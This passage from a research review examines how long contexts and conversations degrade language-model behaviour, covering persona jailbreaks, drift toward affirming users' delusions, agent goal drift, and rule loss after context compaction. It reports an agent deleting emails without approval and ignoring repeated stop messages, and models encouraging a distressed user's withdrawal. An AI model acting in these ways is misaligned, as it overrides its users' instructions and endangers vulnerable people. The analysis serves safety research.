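But some of this loss has nothing to do with attention. The prompt doesn't indicate which of two codes for the river is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. Splitting probability evenly between the two codes would account for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which is half the measured loss with one rival. At 32,000 tokens there were about 50 rivals on average, and guessing evenly would account for about 3.9 of the 4.8 nats that Qwen lost. The experiment shows that contradictions cause large losses, but it overstates how badly similar text distracts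 a model when the question has a clear answer.

Liu also recorded the share of attention that went to the correct sentence. Over 126,473 trials with five models, that share explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained at most 8%. For Qwen, the loss stayed near zero until the share fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. If refusals had a similar threshold, a model could seem unaffected over a wide range of lengths and then fail suddenly. In contexts without a rival code, however, attention explained at most 10% of the variation, so most of its predictive power came from contexts with contradictory codes.

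#### What masking measures

Masking is the strongest evidence that length alone does harm, but Liu argues that it measures the effect of a gap in position numbers instead. Masking 30,000 tokens while keeping the position numbers makes the visible text jump from, say, position 100 to position 30,100. Training text contains no such gaps. In the river test at 32,000 tokens, Qwen was right at least 96% of the time when it could see the filler, but only about half the time when the filler was masked. Hiding irrelevant text should not make a fact harder to find, so the gap is a more likely cause than length.

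This weakens the masking result but not Du and colleagues' whole case. Their essays, which were ordinary visible prose, also lowered accuracy. In Liu's own tests on MMLU, about 4,000 tokens of blank spaces cut Qwen's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text of the same length left it at 57.5%. Blank spaces may just be another unusual input. But copying a code is easier than solving a problem, so a model could find the right passage in a long context and still use it badly.

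An experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that length, or at least unrelated text, has a separate effect. They started with 131,000 tokens, of which about 26,000 were closely related passages, and removed only random Wikipedia passages, leaving the related ones in place. Accuracy rose about as much as when they removed related passages from a context made mostly of them. If random passages drew as little attention as the repeated filler sentence, removing them should have made little difference.

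*MUDDLE* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a newer model, GPT-5 mini. Documents on the same topic as the source lowered the model's accuracy more than random documents of the same length, which left it close to its score without any added documents. The effect was small and varied between models. Unrelated text therefore seems to do little harm in some tasks and models and considerable harm in others, much like padding in the refusal experiments.

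#### Does falling attention cause the failure?

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, concluded that attention falls with distance on average, but that this fall does not cause models to fail. They increased the attention that four small models gave to punctuation and function words, such as "the" and "of", by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve overall in any of the models, and they seemed to get worse in one.

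This doesn't contradict *LongGuard*, which raised attention to the harmful passage itself, and only in selected heads. Dangal and Shakya changed attention in every head, and a comma carries little of the information a model needs to find a fact. They also studied only distances of 5 to 100 tokens.

They also argue that the rate of decay did not predict how well models could recall a name from the text, but their evidence is mixed. In the two stronger models, recall improved with distance even as attention fell. This supports their argument, although the spacing between facts changed too. But in a comparison of three models, OPT-1.3B had the smallest drop in attention and the best recall, while GPT-2 had the largest drop and the worst recall. Three models are too few to settle the question, but this order is what one would expect if decay did affect recall. The safer conclusion is that attention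 averaged over all heads is a poor measure of what information a model has picked up from the text.

### Where a passage stands in the context

The formula for attention has no term for position, but position affects attention scores. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models up to 30 short documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. Accuracy was highest when that document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy could drop by more than 20 percentage points, and at worst it was lower than with no documents at all.

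This U-shaped curve has several proposed explanations. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives it mathematically for an untrained transformer. Early tokens can influence the output through many later ones, the last token has a direct path, and tokens in the middle have neither advantage. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) also traces the curve to the architecture, including how models encode position. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a later paper with the same main title, attributes it to training tasks that require a mixture of recent and distant information. An initial bias and training could both contribute.

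The pattern has changed with newer models. *HELMET* (2024) tested inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favored the most recent text and, in long inputs, often did better with the middle than the beginning. In 2025, the retrieval company Chroma tested 18 models and found no notable effect of position in its main task, but accuracy still fell as irrelevant text accumulated. Chroma's report, *Context Rot* (2025), popularized that name for the decline. In *LongGuard*, guardrails still showed the older weakness, catching far more harmful prompts at the edges of a 16,000-word input than in the middle, a difference of 31 points.

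The leading models have since become much better at finding information. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the company's eight-needle test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at up to a million. Chroma describes such tests as requiring the model to pick out a particular one of several similar requests in a long conversation, so a high score depends on telling them apart as well as handling the length.

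#### Positions beyond the trained range

Many models encode position by rotating each query and key vector through angles proportional to the token's position, so the attention score depends on the distance between the two tokens. Different parts of the vector rotate at different speeds, and the slowest may not complete a full turn within the lengths used in training. Greater distances therefore produce angles that did not occur in training.

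Developers can avoid this by compressing the positions. To stretch a window from 32,768 tokens to 131,072, the simplest method divides every position by four, so that a distance of 100,000 tokens becomes 25,000. This also makes neighboring tokens look closer together. A refinement called YaRN compresses mainly the slow rotations. Chroma used YaRN to stretch the Qwen models it tested by the same factor of four, and *LongGuard* applied it to two comparison models to keep them from collapsing on long inputs.

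Even with such methods, positions may cause errors. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a theoretical failure in which two distant positions have almost the same effect on a head's scores, so the head can't distinguish a distractor from the relevant passage. Liu and colleagues had found some evidence that training length sets a limit, since models with a separate encoder were fairly insensitive to the answer's position within the lengths they had trained on but showed the U-shaped curve beyond them. Unfamiliar positions may also explain part of the 18-point loss that *LongGuard* measured with repeated harmful text.

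Positions that a model has learned to read but that its safety examples never reached would be a concrete case of mismatched generalization.

### From retrieval to refusals

These studies measured classifiers and the ability to find or use information, mostly in small models. Any conclusion about refusals in chat models is an inference from these results, and a simple version of that inference has problems.

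A request at the very end of a prompt is well placed to receive attention, and the tendency to refuse it is in the weights, where other text can't dilute it. Dilution more plausibly threatens the detection of a harmful passage buried in a long document, or adherence to a prohibition at the top of an agent's prompt. Dilution should also make refusal rates fall steadily as filler grows, but padding raised them in some models and lowered them in others.

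Overlooking a passage does not explain why a model would act on it. Gemini 3 Flash described harmful procedures hidden in fiction, so it must have found them. Attention dilution could still be responsible if recognizing harm takes more attention than following the text, and the guardrails' drift toward "safe" labels fits this explanation. But the model may equally have recognized the harm and failed to refuse because its training covered few inputs of that length. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by raising attention to the harmful passage, as *LongGuard* did, and checking whether the refusals return.

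## Long conversations between models and simulated users

In the experiments described so far, the model responded to a single long prompt prepared in advance. In a conversation, each user message responds to the model's last answer, and each answer becomes part of the context for the next. To study this, researchers usually have a second language model play the user, which lets them run hundreds of conversations without exposing a real person to a chatbot that may behave badly.

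Much of this work looks for persona drift, in which a model moves away from its trained assistant character during a conversation. Earlier research used the term for personas set by a prompt. In 2024, Li and colleagues wrote a persona into the system prompt, the instructions at the top of the context, and had a model chat with itself. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, summarize the result as significant drift within eight rounds for Llama 2 70B. Li and colleagues attributed the drift to the model's declining attention to the system prompt. Because their persona came from the prompt, its fading is only weak evidence about a character stored in the weights.

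### Measuring the assistant character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in the trained character itself. They first built a measure of how much each of three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, resembles its usual self at a given moment.

The researchers started with 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. For each role they wrote five system prompts and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Another model judged whether each answer was in character, and the researchers dropped those that were not. They then averaged the model's internal activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. They got a vector for the default assistant from answers to the same questions without a role.

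The direction in which the role vectors varied most had fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was close to the second end. The three models ordered the roles along this direction in much the same way, with correlations above 0.92. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

*v* = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the vectors for fully played roles)

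The projection of an activation *h* onto this axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, is high when the model acts like its usual assistant and low when it does not.

The axis also affects behavior. Pushing activations away from its assistant end made the models more willing to give themselves human names and life stories. Pushing toward that end made them resist jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, mostly by redirecting to a harmless answer and only sometimes by refusing. The axis seems to predate safety training, at least in part. Adding it to the activations of pretrained models, which had never been assistants, made them describe themselves more often as supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants.

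### Turns or topics

Lu and colleagues next ran conversations on four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-style emotional support, and the philosophy of AI. For each subject, they invented five users and had a model propose 20 topics per user, which made 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in separate runs. The models under test had no system prompt, and therefore no written persona that they could lose track of.

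In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed within their normal range. In therapy and philosophy conversations, they moved much further from the assistant end. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users. The number of turns can't explain the difference, since 15 turns of debugging caused less drift than 15 turns of emotional disclosure.

Drift could still accumulate with length on some subjects. To examine this, Lu and colleagues converted about 15,000 user messages per model into vectors that represent their meaning, and used these to predict where the model's next answer would fall on the axis. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation (*R*²) in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer.

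Lu and colleagues found that messages predict a model's position well but changes in its position poorly, as expected if the model responds mainly to the latest message. Suppose a distressed message moves such a model 2 units from the assistant end. It would still be 2 units away after five distressed messages, and it would return when a coding question arrived. If drift accumulated instead, the five messages would move the model 10 units, and the coding question would leave it there. Each message would then determine a change in position, so messages should predict changes well.

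The result counts against simple accumulation, but a message about grief also identifies the conversation as a therapy conversation, and positions were lower throughout those. Some of the 53% to 77% could therefore reflect the subject of the whole conversation rather than the message itself. Lu and colleagues note that the user's messages also depend on what came before. A late message is often more intense than an early one because the model has been encouraging the user for ten turns. Sending that late message at the start of a new conversation would show how much the history adds.

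One of their case studies does show a model recovering as a conversation gets longer. The user first told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen's projection climbed back to the assistant range, and it refused the next harmful request, for a fake passport, in half of the repeated runs. The jailbreak was still in the context but further back, so the extra turns had helped.

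### From drift to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model that has left its usual character is more likely to answer harmful questions. They wrote 2,750 opening turns, each giving the model a role and an unrelated question, and followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered the harmful question, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful answers were very rare when the first answer was near the assistant end. Squaring the correlations shows that distance accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

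This experiment used two-turn conversations in which the prompt assigned a role. A few case studies provide the evidence that gradual drift in a longer conversation has the same effect. In one, Llama first described itself as a tool for answering questions, later told an isolated user that their relationship was special, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit drift, which they call activation capping:

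*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *τ* is the lowest projection the method allows. Suppose *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5. If the projection is 8, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* to the activation and raises the projection to 5. The method therefore changes the activation only when the model has moved too far from the assistant. Lu and colleagues applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They set *τ* at the 25th percentile of projections in their role data, which was close to the default assistant's average.

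Capping reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time on the three models, so that reduction would still leave success rates of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by their results on these tests, which may make the outcome look slightly better than it is.

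The jailbreaks were short prompts. To test capping in longer conversations, Lu and colleagues replayed their case studies with it turned on. Llama recognized signs of serious distress that it had previously missed, and Qwen suggested contact with other people instead of promising to be the user's only companion. The replays kept the user's original messages even when they no longer fit the model's new answers. They therefore show that capping improves the model's answers to a given history, but they don't show how a conversation with a capped model would have developed.

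### Where conversations settle

Drift might level off as a conversation grows, or it might continue at a steady rate, in which case a conversation of 200 turns would be far worse than one of 20. Ko and Geiping looked for attractor states, which are stable patterns of behavior that conversations settle into regardless of topic. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns, with one model in favor and the other against. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, and others were two different models. The researchers turned every response into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected style and approach more than subject matter.

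Conversations between copies of the same model started in much the same place, then moved toward regions typical of each model. The broad pattern was the same when both copies had the neutral role of discussant. When Ko and Geiping repeated selected debates with three random seeds, the debates ended in similar regions.

Their main numerical measure of separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between one model's endpoints and those of its nearest neighbor by the spread of the first model's own endpoints. Ko and Geiping take values above 1 as a sign of separation, and all eight models in their table exceed it, with scores from 1.50 to 4.08. But the squared distance between two sets of points always includes the spread of both sets:

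score = 1 + (spread of neighbor + squared distance between centers) / (own spread)

The score therefore can't fall below 1, and two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Only Gemini Flash, at 4.08, is far above 2. The repeated runs are better evidence for attractors than the score is.

When different models debated, each tended to move toward its partner's usual region, but to different degrees. Claude Haiku changed little and drew its partners into its own habits, such as commenting on the discussion itself, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted easily. These are mostly differences in style, and Ko and Geiping did not test refusals. They also describe a more extreme case, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to thanking each other and ended in near-wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy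 slightly amplified the other's tendencies in its replies.

*Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tracked something closer to trained values. It used ten scenarios in which two acceptable values conflict, such as self-direction and security, or concern for others and personal power. Gemma 4 31B played the user for ten turns, and the assistant was Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.1 70B. After every answer, a simple classifier called a linear probe estimated from the assistant's activations which value the assistant was expressing more strongly. All three assistant models favored self-direction and concern for others without being told to.

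The researchers also pushed the assistant toward one value, either with a system prompt or by changing its activations, while the simulated user pushed toward the same value or the opposite one. When they pushed in opposite directions, the value the model already favored prevailed on average in 39 of 48 comparisons. Whether the assistant's instructions or the user favored that value made little difference.

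Scores over the course of a conversation were often quite different from the average. With a system prompt favoring self-direction and a user favoring security, Qwen scored 2.10 for self-direction at first, fell below 0.5 by the second turn and stayed there. Liscio and colleagues describe this as an early effect that fades. However, the first user message was the same fixed text in every condition, and the user model took over from the second turn. Qwen's score therefore dropped when the user first applied real pressure, then stayed level for eight turns, which looks more like a response to that pressure than erosion with length. Llama 70B did decline gradually, from 1.13 to 0.40, while Llama 8B held steady.

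In another condition, the trained tendency came back. A system prompt and the user both pushed Llama 8B toward personal power, and it moved that way for three or four turns, but by the seventh turn it favored concern for others again. The trained preference outlasted the effect of the instruction. This is a reason to distinguish instructed behavior from trained behavior, because a study that measured only "drift" would count this return to trained values as a failure.

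Changing the activations kept the models closer to the chosen value than system prompts did, but sometimes severely damaged their answers. When Liscio and colleagues pushed Qwen toward security by adding a fixed vector, its answers collapsed into repetition and its coherence score fell from about 84 out of 100 to 25 or less. A variant that pushed less when the model was already close to the target reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Activation capping showed no such damage on its four benchmarks, but those use short prompts, so the results don't rule out damage in long conversations.

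The probe was also only moderately accurate on labeled text, and the researchers did not check its scores on conversations against human judgment. The values studied were not matters of safety, since either side of each conflict could be appropriate.

### Drift toward affirming delusions

Agreement with a user's delusions is a more serious kind of drift. In one case study by Lu and colleagues, a simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious. Qwen hedged at first, but after the user kept pressing and mentioned that relatives were worried, it replied, "You're touching the edges of something real."

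Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tried to find out why models do this. The study is small. Luthra ran most of the tests on one Claude Haiku model (the post gives its version as both 4.5 and 5.5) and some on DeepSeek V4-Flash and a Qwen model. Luthra took claims that the models had affirmed in conversation and presented them in isolation. The models criticized these claims correctly, so they had not affirmed them out of ignorance.

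Luthra also interrupted the conversations by telling the model at the fourth turn to be honest, by telling it that its engagement had made the user more confident, or by asking it to assess its own behavior. Each interruption led to clear disagreement with the user, but once the simulated user returned to the original line of argument, the models went back to affirming it within a few turns. Neither removing the emotional content nor stating how senior the user was made a clear difference, though Luthra tested each on a single model with few conversations.

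Luthra favors the explanation that the model follows the example of its own earlier answers, though the study did not test this. Ten affirmations would then outweigh one correction, much as the in-context learning account of many-shot jailbreaking would predict. But models have also been found to respond mostly to the latest message, so the correction may instead lose its effect because the user has started pressing again. Researchers could test which explanation is right by keeping the user's messages and replacing the model's earlier affirmations with criticism. If the model still gave in, its own past answers would not be the main cause.

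Moving a claim from isolation into a conversation also changes nearly everything at once, including length, the user's pressure and the surrounding story. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) use a narrower comparison in *Lost in Delusion*. They present the same harmful behavior in distressed conversations with and without delusional content, which helps separate the effect of the delusion from that of the distress.

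Not every model drifts toward agreement. 404 Media reported on a study in which chatbots talked with a user who showed signs of delusion, and the safer models became more cautious as the chats went on. A Slashdot post lists the five models tested, of which GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did best, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst. A long history can evidently help a model as well as mislead it, because warning signs that are ambiguous in one message become clearer over twenty.

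Repeated pressure doesn't always erode a model's behavior steadily. In *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, Hedrih (2026) describes a test of seven models in which the user kept repeating the same false statement. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed it. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting the statement.

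### A formula for tipping points

Sudden switches are the subject of a mathematical model from George Washington University. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, represent desirable content by a vector *B*, undesirable content by a vector *D* and each item in the conversation so far by a vector *P*ᵢ. They reduce the whole network to a single attention head and derive the number of desirable outputs that the model will produce before it switches:

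*n*\* = Σᵢ (*P*ᵢ·*B* − *P*ᵢ·*D*) · e^(*P*ᵢ·*B*/*T*) / [(*B*·*D* − *B*·*B*) · e^(*B*·*B*/*T*)]

- The numerator measures how strongly the conversation so far favors desirable content.
- The denominator measures how far each desirable output pushes the model toward undesirable content.
- *T* is a scaling constant set by the architecture.
- The result is rounded up to a whole number, with zero as the minimum.

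In the model, good output can lead to bad output only when *B*·*D* is greater than *B*·*B*, so that a context full of desirable content matches the undesirable vector better than the desirable one. If *B*·*D* is smaller, desirable output can reinforce itself indefinitely.

Johnson and Huo use two-dimensional vectors to compare two equally long conversations, in each of which two neutral items surround two items of added content. With *T* set to 1, the formula gives 0.14 when the added content leans toward the undesirable side, so the model switches after one desirable output. When the added content leans the other way, the formula gives 3.34 and the model switches after four. Content unrelated to both vectors adds nothing to the numerator, and an earlier version of the theory, *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), likewise treats the effect of neutral words in the prompt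 as negligible. In this theory, length matters mainly because the model's own output accumulates.

Johnson and Huo's tests were much narrower than the phrase "conversational tipping points" suggests. They used six models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. These models were trained only to continue text and had no safety training. In the main test, each model continued four short prompts for 300 tokens, and the researchers looked for the point at which the text became false, harmful or degenerate. This measured single continuations, not long conversations. They also showed that GPT-2's answers changed depending on the earlier exchanges.

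Excluding the control prompts, the formula was reported to be correct for 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt (89%). Always predicting an immediate switch would have been correct for 13, only three fewer. One of the two measures of when a switch occurred compares the same kind of dot products that the formula uses, so some agreement was likely from the start. The other measure is more independent because Claude and human readers classified the sentences by meaning.

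For evidence from a model with safety training, Johnson and Huo used an outside study in which researchers sent ChatGPT 60 risky prompts, 20 times each, and found harmful content in 53% of the 1,200 responses. Johnson and Huo could not inspect ChatGPT's vectors, so they argued only that its pattern of failures was compatible with the formula. They accepted that safety training could move *B* and *D* far enough apart to prevent switching, but argued that new content could make it happen again.

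Later tests covered larger models. *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) reports about 90% accuracy on seven models of up to 12 billion parameters, along with a check on ten leading chatbots. In October, the Russian newspaper Российская газета reported correct predictions in 18 of 19 cases in which a model switched (*Созданная учеными формула ловит момент, когда ИИ начинает давать сомнительные ответы*, 2026). That figure leaves out false alarms, so a formula that predicted a switch in every conversation would score 19 out of 19.

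### What simulated users can show

Simulated users are well suited to comparisons because researchers can give two models the same kind of user, or change only the subject, and repeat the conversation as often as they like. This is why the contrast between coding and therapy in the work of Lu and colleagues is convincing. Only an unusual flaw in the simulated users would produce it in three models with three different user models.

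Simulated conversations are much less suited to estimating how often a behavior occurs. Researchers choose the subjects and write the characters, often to provoke the behavior they want to study. A model told to play someone with a delusion may insist on it in every message, whereas a person might get bored, change the subject or end the conversation. Someone in real distress may also write in ways that a model wouldn't reproduce.

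The simulated user is also a language model with its own tendencies. Ko and Geiping found that conversation partners pull each other toward their usual styles, so some of an assistant's apparent drift may come from the simulated user. Lu and colleagues guarded against this with three user models and had people read the transcripts. Liscio and colleagues used only one user model, so they based their conclusions on differences between conditions.

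A model's behavior can also depend on how people access it. Most researchers send messages through an API, the interface for programmers, while most people use an app that may add its own instructions and safeguards. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the API and the app, using 56 conversations of 20 turns on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.

These conversations contain few tokens. If each message and each answer had 500 tokens, 15 turns would total 15,000, less than a quarter of the longest book passages in the tests by Fu and colleagues. Attention dilution and unfamiliar positions should have only a small effect at that length, so the drift in these studies probably comes from what the simulated user and the model wrote. Conversations of ten or twenty turns also provide little evidence about what happens when someone returns to one conversation every day for a month.

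## Agents that lose the rules and goals written in their prompts

An agent's training may include nothing that corresponds to a prompt instruction such as maximizing a fund's profit or asking before deleting anything. Over a long run, the agent may stop following an instruction that is still in its context, or lose the instruction when compaction replaces the older history with a summary.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

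Goal drift is an agent's departure over time from the goal its prompt assigned. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Technical Report* by having agents manage the stock portfolio of a fictional firm. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. Each step covered one quarter, in which the agent read market data and used tools to buy and sell. Stakeholder emails and news articles pushed it toward the other goal but contained no order to switch.

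The main drift score compares two runs, one without pressure from emails and articles and one with it. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal without the pressure and 60% with it, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

All four agents drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal, whether that goal was to maximize profit or to cut emissions. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only", significantly lowered the scores in every case.

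Changing goals partway through was harder. The agent was instructed in its prompt to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, then to return to that goal and sell the high-emission stocks. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens, even after 64 steps of pursuing profit. In 240 runs it never put new money into stocks that conflicted with its goal, though in the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. In general, the agents were more likely to keep earlier purchases that conflicted with their goal than to make new ones.

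A longer profit phase adds both tokens between the system prompt and the current decision and examples of the agent pursuing profit. Arike and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They first replaced the phase with one user message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku still failed to sell old stocks. They then restored the user messages and replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of meaningless replies, and tended to rise most in the agents that had drifted most before. Arike and colleagues concluded that imitation of past behavior matters more than distance, but they called this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

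Both tests have weaknesses. A repeated token is easy to ignore, so the first test is weak evidence of how agents handle 90,000 tokens of varied and relevant text. In the second, an agent that imitates random strings can't trade, which counts as drift even though it hasn't adopted another goal. Still, imitation would explain why agents withstood steady pressure more easily than a change of goal, because an agent that copies its own earlier trades will keep to its goal as long as the goal stays the same.

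### Drift taken over from a weaker agent

If agents imitate the history in their context, a reliable agent should do worse when it takes over from an unreliable one. Arike and colleagues saw hints of this when Claude 3.5 Sonnet continued runs that GPT-4o mini had started. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this prediction on newer models in the same simulation.

On their own, the newer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) barely drifted from the profit goal over 30 steps of pressure. Menon and colleagues then gave each model the history of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it trade for ten more steps. Qwen and the standard version of Gemini generally drifted further. Models that reason before answering drifted less, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. When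 the inherited history included a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned one.

Some of this drift is milder than it sounds. The study's score runs from 0, when all the money is in the right stocks, to 1, when it is all in the wrong ones, and includes stocks the previous agent bought. After the temporary goal, many models named the correct goal and invested every new budget accordingly, but left the inherited stocks alone. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included existing holdings. Models that kept the inherited stocks may have misread their instructions or been reluctant to undo earlier work.

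The effect was also weaker in a second simulation, in which agents sorted the queue in an emergency room. Most models recovered there after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because sorting a list leaves less room for interpretation than managing a portfolio.

Menon and colleagues tested whether models drifted because they gave too little priority to the system prompt. They placed a user message with the opposite goal right after the system prompt and recorded which one the agent followed. Both GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen followed it the next most often, but was among the models most affected by an inherited history. Gemini mostly followed the user in this test but did better than Qwen in others. How well a model followed the system prompt at the start of a run therefore poorly predicted how it behaved after a misleading history.

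A model's own history can have the same effect. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximizing profit.

### Prohibitions and requirements

Some instructions tell an agent to do something in every answer, and others tell it never to do something. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that the prohibitions wear off with length while the requirements hold. The agents worked through a scripted investigation of a server fault. At turn 2 they read a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about formatting. After between 5 and 25 turns, the user asked for a long technical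 summary, which a program checked against each rule. These are the percentages of answers from Mistral Large 3 that followed five of the rules, with 30 trials at each length:

| Turn | Include the incident number | No bullet points | No code blocks | No headers | No "however" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 73 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 53 | 93 | 100 | 90 |
| 13 | 100 | 37 | 73 | 100 | 97 |
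| 16 | 100 | 33 | 77 | 93 | 97 |
| 20 | 100 | 27 | 80 | 97 | 93 |
| 25 | 100 | 20 | 53 | 87 | 100 |

The paper's headline figure, a fall in compliance from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, covers only the rule against bullet points. Compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, but the other prohibitions mostly held, and compliance with the ban on the first person never fell below 97%. Similarly, Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, while its compliance with the other prohibitions stayed at 90% or above. At every length, Qwen also left out a marker required at the end of every answer in more than half of the trials. Gemma 4 31B broke no rule in 178 trials under these conditions. The data therefore show only that some models lose some prohibitions.

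Gamage attributes the decay to attention dilution, but could not measure attention because the models were available only through APIs. One of the study's comparisons is evidence against this explanation. In a second set of trials, 20 descriptions of extra tools added about 10,000 tokens to the context. Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule was lower with the extra text at turn 5 (50% against 73%), but not at turn 16 (43% against 33%) or turn 25 (20% in both). If the number of tokens caused the decay, compliance should have been lower with the longer prompts at all three turns. In two other models, Gamage replaced the added descriptions with neutral ones of similar length and found that the original descriptions' content accounted for 62% to 100% of their effect.

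Imitation fits these results at least as well as dilution does. A model that includes the incident number in one answer has an example to follow in the next. If it uses bullet points once, against the rules, it has an example of that too. Gamage acknowledges that the study can't separate the two explanations. One test would be to edit the earlier answers so they all obey the rules, then see whether compliance still falls.

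Bullet points and code blocks are also strong habits in technical writing, so a model has to suppress its default behavior to follow these rules. Gamage did not test prohibitions that training already favors, such as "never reveal credentials."

### Rules that disappear in a summary

In all of these experiments, the instruction stayed in the context, but compaction can remove it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to delete and to take no action until told. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records that the agent tried to delete emails and that Yue had to stop it from the computer it was running on. Willison quotes Yue's explanation that the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. The loss of the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent also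 carried on after several new messages telling it to stop.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept Yue's rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing (37%).

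The missing rule may not explain all 30 cases, because after compaction the user sent a message such as "continue", which an agent could take as permission. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule at that point, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The summary can also change the task. In one session, the user had asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional email.

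*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) used a better control, sending the same forbidden request with and without compaction. Each of seven models received a rule, did some harmless work and then got a request that the rule prohibited. No model broke a rule with the full history in view. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30% overall, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Models that had never received the rule did what it prohibited in 47% of runs.

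Chen then tested whether the missing rule caused the violations. In 81 runs with compaction, three model judges voted on whether the summary still contained the rule. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 runs where it did, but broke it in 40% of the other 63. Chen also edited the summaries directly. GLM-5.1 never broke the rule with an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, but did so 60% of the time with a summary that lacked the rule. Putting the rule back into the same summary brought the rate to zero. A history of 5,900 tokens is too short to show much about the effect of length in general, but the edited summaries show that deleting the rule is enough to cause violations.

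The risk depends on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's, so its low rate came from careful summarizing. Shorter summaries also kept the rule less often. The share that kept it fell from 88% to 23% when Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15.

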